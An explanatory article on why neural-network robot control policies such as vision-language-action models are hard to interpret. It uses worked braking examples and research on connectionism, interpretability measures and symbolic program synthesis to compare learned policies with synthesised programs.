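# Why learned robot control programs are hard to explain, and how symbolic program synthesis compares

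## Two ways of producing a robot's control program

A robot's control program is the part of its software that turns sensor readings and any instruction into the robot's next actions. Roboticists also call it a policy. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but the work is hard. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), they must build software that extracts useful features from the raw sensor data, then devise a mapping from those features to motor commands.

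A computer can also produce the policy automatically, by training or by search. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network's outputs match recorded demonstrations or earn a high reward. The result is a very long list of numbers, and nobody has named what each one stands for. Search goes through the programs that a small programming language allows until it finds one that does the task. A person can read the resulting program, which uses terms such as "distance to obstacle". Trained policies have a reputation for being hard to explain. Proposed reasons include the form in which a network holds information, its size and training history, and the fact that a robot's behaviour depends on its body and surroundings as well as on its program.

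### The control loop

A policy runs in a loop. The robot reads its sensors, computes an action, moves and reads again, and the new readings depend partly on how it has just moved. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that real robots run many such loops at different speeds. In its example of a small drone, the object detector handles about 30 camera frames a second, the three-dimensional map updates about twice a second, a planner computes a new path about 10 times a second, and the flight controller corrects the motion about 200 times a second.

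A learned policy usually sends its output to a faster, hand-written control loop. *Tune to Learn* (2026) describes a robot arm whose network outputs desired joint positions 50 times a second. A conventional controller converts these into motor torques 1,000 times a second using the formula τ = K_p(q_des − q) − K_d q̇ + τ_ff, where q_des is the desired position, q the present position, q̇ the joint's speed and τ_ff an added torque, while K_p and K_d set the stiffness and damping. The arm behaves as if a damped spring were pulling it towards the last position the network requested. So even when a neural network produces all the inputs to this controller, how hard the arm pushes against an obstruction depends in part on a formula with named terms.

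### How a vision-language-action model works

Many of today's trained policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which are large networks that take camera images, an instruction and the robot's state, and output motor actions. The newsletter Understanding AI traces them to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. RT-2 received a camera image with a written request and returned a short string of numbers that set the position, angle and opening of the gripper. The arm moved a few inches, the network received a new image, and the cycle repeated. Even the smallest version produced only about five actions a second, and the movements were jerky.

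A later and widely used VLA is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) used it to control wheeled robots with two arms, which tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. When somebody tells such a robot to put away the dishes, the software receives the instruction, images from the robot's cameras and the angles of its joints. It cuts the images into patches and turns every patch, joint reading and fragment of the instruction into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, with about two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Each layer of the transformer recombines the lists, so that the numbers for one patch come to depend on the other patches and on the instruction. The transformer first produces a subtask as text, such as "pick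 up the plate".

A smaller transformer of about 300 million parameters, the action expert, then produces the movement. It starts from a block of random numbers, with a row for each of 50 future moments and a column for each of the 18 or 19 quantities the robot can control, and refines the block in ten passes. This method is called flow matching. During training, the researchers mixed recorded movements a with random noise ω in varying proportions, τa + (1 − τ)ω, where τ is now the share of recorded movement, and adjusted the network to estimate the difference ω − a. On the robot, each pass subtracts part of the estimated difference, until a usable movement remains.

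Black and colleagues write the whole policy as a product,

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ),

where o stands for the images and joint readings, ℓ for the instruction, ℓ̂ for the subtask and a for the block of actions. The instruction affects the movement only by way of the subtask. So a readable phrase does stand between the request and the motion, and it has a real causal role. It gives no reason, though, why the gripper closes on the rim of the plate at one angle and not another. That depends on the activations, the numbers that the units inside the network take for a given input.

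The block of 50 actions is called a chunk. Every 20 milliseconds, the robot's controllers receive one row of it as a set of targets, which they follow without further path planning or collision checks. Chunks are used because large networks are slow. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) puts one pass through a VLA at 50 to 300 milliseconds, while joint controllers need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. The robot can carry out one chunk while the network computes the next. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) treats starting that computation before the current chunk ends as the first requirement of a real-time system.

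The drawback is that new images have no effect on the part of a chunk that the robot is already carrying out. According to *Physical AI* (2026), π0, the predecessor of π0.5, executes 25 of its 50 actions, which takes half a second, before it plans again. With a computing delay of 100 milliseconds, the first of those actions is based on an image 100 milliseconds old, and the twenty-fifth on one 580 milliseconds old. If a cup slides in the meantime, only the joint controllers respond, and they hold the arm to its commanded positions whether or not those still make sense. To explain why the arm moved as it did at a given instant, one has to go back to the earlier image.

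Nobody wrote the steps by which the network turns images into movements. For the wheeled robots alone, Black and colleagues gathered about 400 hours of demonstrations in about 100 homes. Training then raised the probability that the network assigns to the demonstrators' actions, given the same images and instruction. This is called imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the network controls the robot during training, a reward signal scores the results, and actions that score well become more likely.

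### Searching for a program

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a requirement. The logician Alonzo Church posed an early version of the problem for circuits in 1957. The designer supplies the requirement, which may be a logical specification, a set of examples or a reward. The designer also supplies a domain-specific language, a small programming language whose terms and grammar determine which programs are possible.

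Suppose a robot is moving at v metres per second towards an obstacle d metres ahead, and its program must be written in a language with d, v, constants, addition, multiplication, "less than" and "if … then … else". At 5 m/s the robot should brake for an obstacle 4 metres away but drive on if it is 5 metres away. At 9 m/s it should brake at 7 metres. The program "brake if d < 4.5" fits both cases at 5 m/s but fails at 9 m/s, so the search discards it and tries conditions that involve speed. Both "brake if d < 0.5 + 0.8v" and "brake if d < 0.9v" fit all three cases, and choosing between them requires more examples or a preference built into the search. Practical algorithms are far more sophisticated than trying candidates one by one, but they also search for a program within a fixed language.

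A policy found by such a search is called a programmatic policy. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) proposed using these policies instead of neural networks in reinforcement learning, arguing that programs are easier for people to interpret and can be verified with symbolic methods. The programming language limits what a policy can express. *DiPRL* (2026) finds strong policies in a language that has only "if" and "else", but acknowledges that a task that needs loops may end up with a readable but weaker program. It also leaves open whether people find its programs easier to understand. Language models that write robot code are a newer source of readable policies.

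### One braking policy in two forms

Under the rule "brake if d < 0.5 + 0.8v", the robot keeps half a metre in hand plus the distance it covers in 0.8 seconds. (Real braking distance grows with the square of speed; the straight line keeps the arithmetic short.) Now take a neural network for the same job, with two internal units:

h1 = max(0, 0.3v − d + 5)

h2 = max(0, 0.5v + 1)

The robot brakes when h1 + h2 exceeds 5.5. Each unit multiplies the inputs by weights, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. The newsletter Construction Physics describes this as the basic operation of a common kind of network.

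| Speed v | Distance d | 0.5 + 0.8v | Rule | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4.5 | brake | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 | brake |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | drive on | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 | drive on |
| 9 | 8 | 7.7 | drive on | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | drive on |
| 10 | 7 | 8.5 | brake | 1 | 6 | 7.0 | brake |
| 10 | 100 | 8.5 | drive on | 0 | 6 | 6.0 | brake |

The two policies agree exactly from 0 to 9 m/s. At those speeds h2 is always positive, so only h1 can drop to zero, which it does once d reaches 0.3v + 5. While h1 is positive, the sum is 0.8v − d + 6, which exceeds 5.5 exactly when d < 0.5 + 0.8v, the same condition the rule uses. When h1 is zero, the sum is 0.5v + 1, which doesn't exceed 5.5 at speeds up to 9 m/s, so the robot drives on under the network. It also drives on under the rule, because 0.3v + 5 is at least 0.5 + 0.8v at those speeds.

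Above 9 m/s, the network makes the robot brake at every distance. When the obstacle is 100 metres away and the robot is moving at 10 m/s, h1 is 0 and h2 is 6, so the robot stops for an obstacle that would not trigger the rule. Tests that went no higher than 9 m/s would not reveal this difference.

Neither unit represents a stopping distance. The value of h1 falls as the obstacle gets further away, but a stopping distance would not. The value of h2 depends only on speed, but it equals 0.5 + 0.8v at only one speed, about 1.7 m/s. The rule's 0.8 appears nowhere in the network; it is the sum of the speed weights in h1 (0.3) and h2 (0.5). The half-metre margin also comes from combining constants, 5 + 1 − 5.5, and is unrelated to the 0.5 in h2.

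This is the difference between symbolic and subsymbolic policies. A symbolic policy consists of discrete terms with a stated meaning, such as "distance to obstacle" or "gripper closed", while a subsymbolic policy works through numerical quantities that have no stated meaning individually. Both forms can produce the same behaviour. For a robot that moves forward, this network has an exact symbolic equivalent: brake if d < 0.5 + 0.8v or v > 9. A reader can see from this rule that the robot behaves oddly at high speed, because it brakes whenever v exceeds 9, whatever the distance to the obstacle.

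### Three requests for explanation

People who ask for an explanation of a robot's behavior may want to know why it just took a particular action, what it will do in a new situation, or why someone designed it to behave that way. Answering one of these questions may not help with the others.

Which of them matters depends on who is asking. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) argues that a system is opaque only relative to a person who lacks the knowledge their role requires. He takes the roles from Tomsett and colleagues' *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) and matches them with questions from the vision scientist David Marr. Operators, who enter inputs and receive outputs, need to know what the system does, meaning which output follows from which input. Examiners, such as forensic investigators, need to know why it does so, which Zednik explains by the environment in which the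 system learned or works. Creators need to know how the system gets from input to output, and sometimes where in the hardware this happens, because they have to change the system.

Zednik's main example is a bank's loan software, but an operator standing next to a moving machine needs more explanation than a bank clerk does. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a draft transparency standard, lists two functions for robot users: one that answers "why did you just do that?" and a more demanding one that answers "what would you do if …?". For accident investigators, the draft specifies a time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and motor outputs, then at higher levels the robot's high-level decisions, and finally the reasons for them. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) includes an optional field for such reasons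 in its design for a robot's flight recorder. A symbolic policy can fill that field with the condition that held at the time. π0.5 could fill it with "pick up the plate", which would do little to help an investigator find out why the plate broke.

Suppose the braking robot, controlled by the network, brakes to a stop from 10 m/s with 100 metres clear ahead, and a vehicle behind runs into it. The operator asks why it braked. A useful answer would be "because it was going faster than 9 m/s". The operator would learn nothing useful from "because h1 + h2 was 6, and the limit is 5.5", even though it is true. The engineer asks what the robot will do at 12 m/s or with a heavier load, and also needs to understand the network's inner workings to repair them.

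The investigator wants to know why the robot braked and also how it came to have such a policy. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock accident with a wearable robot, staged with volunteers, in which investigators had to establish what happened, why it happened and how to prevent it from happening again. Even the readable version of the policy is not enough to explain how the robot came to have it. The investigator cannot tell from the clause "or v > 9" whether somebody wanted a speed limit or the examples simply stopped at 9 m/s, and has to look in the specification or the training data. Zednik retells an old and probably apocryphal story of a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones by the weather, because the photographs of friendly tanks were all taken on a sunny day. Searching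 the training data would take a long time for π0.5, because 97.6% of the examples in its first phase of training came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, such as other robots and the web.

### Simulatability and faithfulness

Simulatability is how well a person can work out from the policy itself what it will do in a given situation. Under the strict test in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses much the same test. Other researchers give people an explanation instead of the model and score their predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, where people predict the output for a given input, from counterfactual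 simulation, where they see one input with its output and predict what happens when the input changes.

The two-unit braking network easily passes Lipton's test of simulatability, since anyone can do the sums on paper. It fails his test of decomposability, which requires each part of the model to have its own intuitive explanation. In a very long rule list, every line may make sense even though nobody can follow the whole, so a symbolic policy is not necessarily simulatable. Lipton concludes that such a list can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

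Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what actually causes the policy's action. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Suppose the network drives the robot at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 7 metres ahead. The robot brakes, and an onlooker explains that the obstacle was too close. The explanation is plausible and fits the action, and the rule would have braked too. But h2 alone already exceeds the limit, so the robot would have braked even with 100 metres clear. Only changing the distance reveals the mistake. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People can judge whether an explanation sounds right, but not whether it matches how the model works, because if they knew that, they would not need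 an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models reputed to be "inherently interpretable".

They also don't expect any explanation of a complex model to be faithful everywhere, because an explanation that simplifies must lose something. They want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, which may differ between regions of inputs. The rule "brake if d < 0.5 + 0.8v" describes exactly when the braking network stops the robot at speeds up to 9 m/s. Above that speed, the rule is wrong whenever the road ahead is clear.

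## The view that subsymbolic representation makes learned control opaque

According to one account, trained policies are hard to explain because of the form in which a network holds information, regardless of the network's size or how it came about. On this account, descriptions of a policy normally hold only under some conditions, as the braking rule does.

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) introduced the terms this account uses. Smolensky was writing about human minds, particularly what he called the intuitive processor, which handles everything people do without consciously following rules. His examples include perception and practised movement, which a robot's policy also handles. He presented his ideas as hypotheses to be tested and did not argue that they were true.

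### An exact description only at the level of units

On Smolensky's hypothesis, the state of the intuitive processor is a list of numbers, one for each unit, which change according to equations whose parameters hold the system's knowledge. The concepts people use to describe a task correspond to patterns of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. As a result, a complete, formal and precise description is generally feasible only at the level of the units. Any description in everyday concepts will be incomplete, informal or approximate.

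His reason is a trade-off between the complexity of meanings and the complexity of operations. A symbolic program can give its symbols simple meanings because it can perform operations of any complexity on them. A unit in a network can only do simple arithmetic on its inputs. Smolensky argues that if each unit stood for something as simple as a word, the network could not handle a task like answering questions, so the units need more complex meanings.

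An ordinary computer also has levels, but its source code describes exactly what the program does, so nobody has to read the machine code to predict the result. Smolensky instead compares the levels of a network to quantum and classical mechanics. The classical laws work well under familiar conditions, but explaining when they fail requires quantum mechanics.

His own example is a network, built with a colleague, that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistor increases. Many units each encode one permitted combination of changes in voltage, current and resistance, but no unit contains Ohm's law, which relates these quantities. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always gives the physically correct answer. Given contradictory information, it settles on a state that satisfies as many constraints as possible,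 and it may violate Ohm's law. The explanation that the network applies Ohm's law would pass most tests but would be wrong about the mechanism. The designers put in the network's knowledge by hand, so this mismatch did not come from training.

The hypothesis does not hold for every network. The two-unit braking network has an exact equivalent in everyday terms, but its inputs, distance and speed, already had names. An exact formula for π0.5 would have to start from the brightness of individual pixels and would have no terms for plates or grippers.

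### One concept, many units

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes two ways a network can represent things. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things.

The second arrangement is harder to read, but it makes a network generalise. In their example, learning that chimpanzees like onions changes the connections from all the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so the network's estimated probability that gorillas like onions rises too. In the same way, a robot trained to lift mugs may also get better at lifting cups. The drawback is that no single place in the network holds the fact about chimpanzees, since each connection helps to store many facts.

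Even the pattern for a single concept can vary with context. Smolensky discusses a proposal to find a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee. The remainder includes features such as brown liquid touching porcelain. Repeating the subtraction with a can of coffee gives a different remainder. The two remainders are similar enough to have similar effects, but neither is *the* representation of coffee. A label that fits the pattern in one situation may therefore be slightly inaccurate in another.

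A little algebra shows why individual units need not mean anything at all. Suppose a policy computes its output in two linear layers, which only multiply and add. The input x consists of the distance d and the speed v. The first layer computes h = W₁x, and the second computes y = W₂h, with

W₁ = [1 0; 0 1] and W₂ = [−1 0.8],

where a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. The first unit's value is then d, the second unit's value is v, and the output is y = 0.8v − d. If the robot brakes whenever y exceeds −0.5, it follows the familiar rule, d < 0.5 + 0.8v.

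The matrix M = [2 1; 1 1] has the inverse M⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2]. If we replace W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ = [−1.8 2.6], the first unit computes 2d + v and the second computes d + v. The output is −1.8(2d + v) + 2.6(d + v), which simplifies to 0.8v − d, the same as before.

| Distance d | Speed v | Units before | Units after | Output y in both | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4, 5 | 13, 9 | 0 | brake |
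| 5 | 5 | 5, 5 | 15, 10 | −1 | drive on |
| 7 | 9 | 7, 9 | 23, 16 | 0.2 | brake |

This is a change of basis. Both units now respond to something different, but the robot behaves identically for every input. Any other invertible matrix could replace M without changing the behaviour, so infinitely many networks share it. If training scores only the output, they all get the same score, including the one whose units represent things we can name.

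Most layers in a real network also apply a non-linear step, as the units of the braking network do. Mixing the units before that step would usually change the output, so there is less freedom to mix them, although transformers do contain pairs of matrices with no such step between them. Mixing is also easy to undo in the linear case, because multiplying the new units by M⁻¹ recovers distance and speed. Smolensky points out that in a purely linear network, the patterns that stand for concepts obey exactly the same kind of laws as the units, whereas in a non-linear network they do so only approximately. So there are two separate difficulties: the meaningful quantities may be spread across the units, in which case the right change of basis will find them, or there may be no exact law in terms of concepts, in which case relabelling will not produce one.

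### Movement without natural divisions

The problem is worse for robots than for chatbots, which produce words, because a robot's inputs and outputs are mostly continuous. Nothing in a block of numbers from π0.5 marks where reaching ends and grasping begins, so people who divide the movement into "reach", "grasp" and "lift" choose the boundaries themselves.

The divisions may not match how the network produces the movement, either. Smolensky describes work from 1986 in which a network generates a series of actions as one continuous path through its possible states, which must pass through certain regions at certain times but is otherwise free. How the network carries out one action then depends on the actions that follow, much as a speaker's lips begin to round before an "oo" sound. If a robot arm works like this, the angle at which it approaches a plate may depend partly on where it will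 move the plate next, and an explanation of the grasp alone would leave that out.

A term like "gripper closed" needs a threshold on the sensor reading. A programmer writing a symbolic policy chooses one, and the policy then treats all readings on the same side of it alike. A network can respond to every degree of closure, so a description of its behavior that uses the term loses that information.

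Contact with objects and the ground provides some natural divisions, since a foot either touches the ground or does not. But the effect of contact depends on its timing. A running robot whose foot lands slightly early may trip, so "foot on the ground" can describe a normal stride or the start of a fall. An explanation that distinguishes the two has to include the phase of the stride, which is another continuous variable.

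### How it learned and what it learned

The representation account is about the result of training. In *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, Gim uses the philosopher Boge's 2022 distinction between two dimensions of opacity. H-opacity (h for "how") concerns how a network changes in response to data during training. W-opacity (w for "what") concerns what the network has learned from the data and now relies on.

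The story of the tank classifier shows that understanding how a network was trained is different from knowing what it learned. An engineer could follow every step of the training algorithm and still not notice that the network was responding to sunshine. Showing the network friendly tanks on a cloudy day could reveal this, even to a colleague who knew nothing about the algorithm.

Gim argues that many explanation methods show more of a network's computation but do little to settle what it has learned. Printing h1 + h2 from the braking network would have the same shortcoming.

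### A test on single units

A direct way to find out what a policy has learned is to check whether its units track anything a person could put into words. Wang, Xiao and colleagues did this in a 2023 conference paper, *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*. They studied small networks in three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, making a two-legged robot run, and keeping a car in its lane using camera images. They compared six network designs. In most of the designs, the layer they examined had 4 units for the pendulum, 10 for running and 8 for driving.

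Wang and colleagues ran each trained policy and recorded every unit's activation along with the robot's true state, described in named quantities such as joint angles or the car's distance from the centre of its lane. For each unit, they then fitted a decision tree, which predicts the unit's activation through a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the state. Each path through the tree amounts to a logical rule, such as "the car is at least 0.1 metres to one side and its heading is off by at least 0.1 radians". They used these rules as the candidate meanings, which they had to construct because robot behaviour has no agreed list of factors, whereas image research has factors such as shape and colour.

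Their most informative measure was the mutual information gap. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In simplified form, the gap is

(1/K) Σₖ [I(z*; Pₖ) − I(z′; Pₖ)] / H(Pₖ),

where K is the number of rules, Pₖ indicates whether rule k applies, H(Pₖ) is the uncertainty about that, z* is the unit that carries the most information about it and z′ is the runner-up. (The full version discounts the runner-up's score for overlap between rules.) A value of 1 would mean that every rule had one unit to itself. A low value can mean that several units share a rule or that no unit follows it closely.

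Wang and colleagues also inferred which rule applied from a unit's activation alone, then checked what share of that rule's conditions the robot's true state met. The neural circuit policy, a design with sparse wiring, usually scored best.

| Task | Gap, neural circuit policy | Gap, other five designs | Conditions met, neural circuit policy | Conditions met, other five designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
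| Pendulum | 0.37 | 0.23–0.31 | 47% | 24–30% |
| Running | 0.22 | 0.15–0.19 | 59% | 48–53% |
| Driving | 0.39 | 0.14–0.20 | 60% | 52–62% |

Some units had a recognisable role. In the running robot, one unit's activation rose and fell with the phases of the stride, and another was most active when a foot came down too early and the robot was about to trip or flip forward. But the gaps are far below 1 even in layers of 4 to 10 units, so making a network small evidently does not give each unit its own meaning.

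This early evidence for the representation account has limits. The trees applied at most three tests in sequence, to quantities that people had chosen beforehand. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these quantities may not capture what the policy has learned, and that their rules leave out how a situation develops over time. They also examined units one at a time. If concepts correspond to patterns over many units, low scores are to be expected even if the patterns have clear meanings. The researchers also did not ask people to explain or predict anything.

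Networks with similar numbers of units differed in how well the rules matched them, which suggests that the difference comes from a network's form rather than its number of units. However, the neural circuit policy is also simpler, because its sparse wiring leaves fewer connections to follow.

### Science has hidden variables too

In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine write that a network's parameters lack the standard interpretation that links the terms of a rule to things in the world. The parameters have only an instrumental meaning, as the values that keep the network's errors small. Facchini and Termine call the resulting problem content opacity. They don't think it is the only kind of opacity and, like Zednik, they reject the idea that opacity is a built-in property of a system.

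One can object that scientists do well with variables that nobody has named. Statisticians routinely reduce hundreds of measurements to a few components and use them without saying what each one stands for. Smolensky sees the shift away from everyday meanings as a point in favour of his approach. Physicists explain temperature by the motion of molecules, which are not hot or cold, and he holds that units explain thought in the same way. According to *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan denies that a model has to be simple or transparent for scientists to understand phenomena with it.

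Sullivan's point is of little help with robots, because it concerns scientists who use an opaque model to learn about something else, such as the climate or a disease. When a robot breaks a plate, engineers need to explain the behaviour of the policy itself.

The usual reply to the rest of the objection is that scientists choose their hidden variables and name them. Facchini and Termine's example is the electric field, which nobody can observe. Physicists introduced it to explain how particles act on each other at a distance, and a law relates it to electric charge. In their view, such variables are valuable because they bring many observations together and people can use them to work out how to control what happens. The robot arm's conventional controller is similar. K_p is the stiffness, so an engineer who wants the arm to push less hard against an obstruction lowers K_p. Nobody can look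 up which of π0.5's billions of parameters to change for the same effect.

Smolensky gives another reason the comparison with physics is imperfect. A physicist explains a gas by averaging over its molecules, but averaging over a network's connections would discard the differences between them, which are what the network has learned. Explaining a particular network is more like predicting where 20 of 10,000 particles will go when the particles have different masses and 500,000 different forces act between them.

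The reply shows that network variables currently lack something that scientific variables have, but not that they must always lack it. Psychologists often compute the factors behind a set of test scores before naming them, and researchers could try to do the same with a policy. The gas example is persuasive in large part because a gas has so many particles, so it supports an explanation based on size at least as well as one based on representation.

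### What should follow if the account is right

If subsymbolic representation makes learned control opaque, even a small network should be hard to explain. The results of Wang and colleagues fit this prediction for individual units. The two-unit braking network fits it only partly, because its behaviour is easy to explain even though neither unit has a natural meaning.

This view also implies that learned control could be made less opaque by attaching correct meanings to the network's internal quantities, which may be patterns over many units. Even a plausible label has to be tested. If a pattern means "obstacle too close", changing it should alter the robot's braking in the way the label implies. Researchers try to find and test such meanings with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active features, and with experiments that alter activations inside vision-language-action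 models (VLAs).

On Smolensky's stricter hypothesis, knowing what every unit stands for would still not make a symbolic explanation exact. The designers of the circuit network had that knowledge, and "it applies Ohm's law" was still only an approximation. But the knowledge let Smolensky explain when and why the network would depart from the law, which would probably satisfy an accident investigator. If researchers correctly labelled everything inside π0.5 and still could not explain why it broke a plate, something other than subsymbolic representation would have to be the main cause of its opacity.

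## How symbolic synthesis produces a robot program, and why it is held to explain itself

If learned control is opaque because nobody has given meanings to a network's internal quantities, engineers can try to avoid the problem with program synthesis, which builds the policy from terms that already have meanings. Its advocates argue that the policy needs no separate explanation, because the text people read is also the program the robot runs.

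### The steps of synthesis

Synthesis starts from a specification, which can be a set of demonstrations, a reward or a logical formula. With a reward, the computer must run each candidate program to score it. A formula might require that "whenever the battery is low, the robot eventually reaches the charger". *Robot Action Selection Learning via Layered Dimension Informed Program Synthesis* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2020) describes synthesis from logical formulas as the more common strategy in robotics. This kind of synthesis produces an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, which satisfies the formula by construction.

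Synthesis from demonstrations or rewards usually needs a grammar as well, which is a list of rules for building programs from smaller pieces. Leaving out some details, this is the grammar that Holtz and colleagues use for soccer robots:

```
policy    →  action
          |  if condition then policy else policy
condition →  current action = action
          |  feature < threshold  |  feature > threshold
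          |  condition and condition  |  condition or condition
feature   →  sensed quantity
          |  operation on one or two features
```

Because the rules refer to themselves, even this small grammar permits infinitely many programs. A synthesiser therefore limits how deeply it nests them.

The simplest search is enumeration, which tries programs one after another, usually the shortest first. It works poorly for numbers such as thresholds, because there are too many possible values to try. Many synthesisers therefore leave the numbers blank and pass the incomplete program, called a sketch, to a constraint solver, which is software that finds values satisfying a set of conditions or establishes that there are none.

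Suppose a soccer robot should kick when the ball is 5 or 10 centimetres away, but not when it is 30 centimetres away. For the sketch "kick if distance < ?", the solver might return a threshold of 20. A fourth case might then require the robot not to kick at 7 centimetres, because the ball is moving too fast. No threshold fits all four cases, so the search has to try a different condition, perhaps one that includes the ball's speed.

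A trained network can also guide the search. Verma and colleagues' method searches for programs that imitate a network that already does the task. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) describes a later alternative, LEAPS. LEAPS trains a network to represent programs as points in a space, with programs that behave similarly close together, then searches for a point that decodes into a good program.

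A program that fits every example may still fail on other inputs, so some synthesisers add a check. In the earlier braking example, "brake if d < 0.5 + 0.8v" and "brake if d < 0.9v" both fitted all three cases. If the designer requires a moving robot to brake whenever an obstacle is less than half a metre away, the solver looks for a violation, meaning a distance below 0.5 and a speed above zero at which the program does not brake. For the second program, it might find d = 0.4 and v = 0.2, where the robot does not brake because 0.4 is greater than 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

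The synthesiser adds this violation, called a counterexample, to the examples with the correct action and resumes the search. For "brake if d < 0.5 + 0.8v", the solver proves that no violation exists, because 0.5 + 0.8v is always above 0.5 when the robot is moving forward. The program therefore meets the requirement at every distance and speed, including untested ones, but the solver checks only the requirements that the designer specified.

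### Using physical units to narrow the search

The soccer robot of Holtz and colleagues has three skills: going to the ball, intercepting it and kicking it. Several times a second, the policy uses the current skill and the positions and velocities of the robot and ball to select the next skill.

The synthesis algorithm first sorts the demonstrations by the change of skill they contain, such as from intercepting to kicking. For that change, the positive examples are the moments when the robot went from intercepting to kicking, and the negative examples are those when it was intercepting and did something else. The algorithm then goes through possible forms for the condition that triggers the change, starting with the smallest, and fills them with features such as the distance between the robot and the ball. A constraint solver looks for thresholds that separate the positive examples from the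 negative ones. If none exist, the algorithm tries other features and then larger conditions. Finally, it joins the conditions for all the changes of skill into one program. Engineers can also write part of the program and leave blanks for the algorithm to fill.

Many possible features make no physical sense, such as the sum of a distance d and a speed v. To exclude them, the algorithm records the dimensions of each quantity as exponents of length, time and mass. A distance has the dimensions [1, 0, 0] and a speed has [1, −1, 0]. The algorithm can add or compare two quantities only if their exponents match, so it never generates d + v, but it can generate d/v, which is a time. A second filter compares the values that features take in the demonstrations and keeps only one feature from each group whose values always match.

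Without these filters, the algorithm generated 14,184 candidate features for the attacking robot, too many for synthesis to be practical. Checking units reduced the number to 696, and both filters together reduced it to 175. With only the second filter, 4,971 features remained, and the resulting program scored on 78% of attempts, compared with 87% with both filters. Checking units therefore improved the program as well as speeding up the search, probably because meaningless features can fit a few demonstrations by accident. One risk of the second filter is that it treats x and |x| as the same feature if x is always positive in the demonstrations, although they differ when x is negative.

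Holtz and colleagues compared the synthesised programs with expert-written policies and with an LSTM, a neural network with a memory. The attacker tries to score, and the deflector passes the ball with a single touch. The table gives success rates.

| Setting | Attacker: expert | Attacker: network | Attacker: synthesised | Deflector: expert | Deflector: network | Deflector: synthesised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
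| Simulation | 89% | 78% | 87% | 86% | 70% | 81% |
| Real robot | 42% | 48% | 50% | 70% | 16% | 52% |
| Real robot after repair | 70% | – | 64% | 78% | – | 72% |

The synthesised attacker needed only 750 examples, from ten demonstration runs, while the network learned from 778,408. When the researchers trained the network on the same 750 examples, it scored on 25% of attempts. However, the demonstrations came from the expert-written policies, so the researchers already knew that a compact set of rules could perform the task, which favours synthesis in this comparison.

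On the real robot, the synthesised attacker was at first barely better than the network. The researchers then used a solver to find small adjustments to the program's thresholds that fitted ten runs on the real robot. This raised the program's success rate from 50% to 64%, while ten runs had almost no effect on the network.

### A racing program that imitates a network

A reward only measures how well a whole run went, while a demonstration shows which action is right. A small change to a program can also change its reward unpredictably, which makes the program hard to improve step by step. Verma and colleagues therefore first trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, then used it as a source of correct actions for the program search.

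In their test, the policy had to set the steering and acceleration of a simulated racing car with 29 sensors. The sketch allowed "if" statements that switch between PID controllers, a standard type in engineering. A PID controller adds three terms, each with its own multiplier: the present gap between a reading and its target, the sum of recent gaps, and the latest change in the reading. The search had to choose the sensors, the multipliers and the conditions for switching.

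It begins with a pool of programs that roughly imitate the network and selects the one with the highest reward. It then generates programs with a similar structure, giving priority to short ones, and adjusts their numbers to minimise

Σ ‖e(h) − e_N(h)‖,

where h is a history of sensor readings, e(h) is the program's action and e_N(h) is the network's. The sum runs over a stored set of histories. The search selects the closest imitation and repeats the process until the reward stops rising.

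A slightly inaccurate program soon gets the car into situations that the network would have avoided, such as heading for a wall. So in each round, the algorithm has the current program drive a lap and adds the readings to the stored set, along with the actions the network would have taken. Like counterexamples, these additions cover inputs that the program is likely to handle badly, but they don't prove anything about inputs that never came up, whereas a solver's check does.

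Verma and colleagues also ran the search with parts of the method removed. A dash means that the search found no program within twelve hours that could finish the race.

| Policy | Lap time, CG-Speedway-1 | Lap time, Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| Program from the full method | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| Program without "if" statements | 1:02 | 2:45 |
| Search without the network | 2:07 | – |
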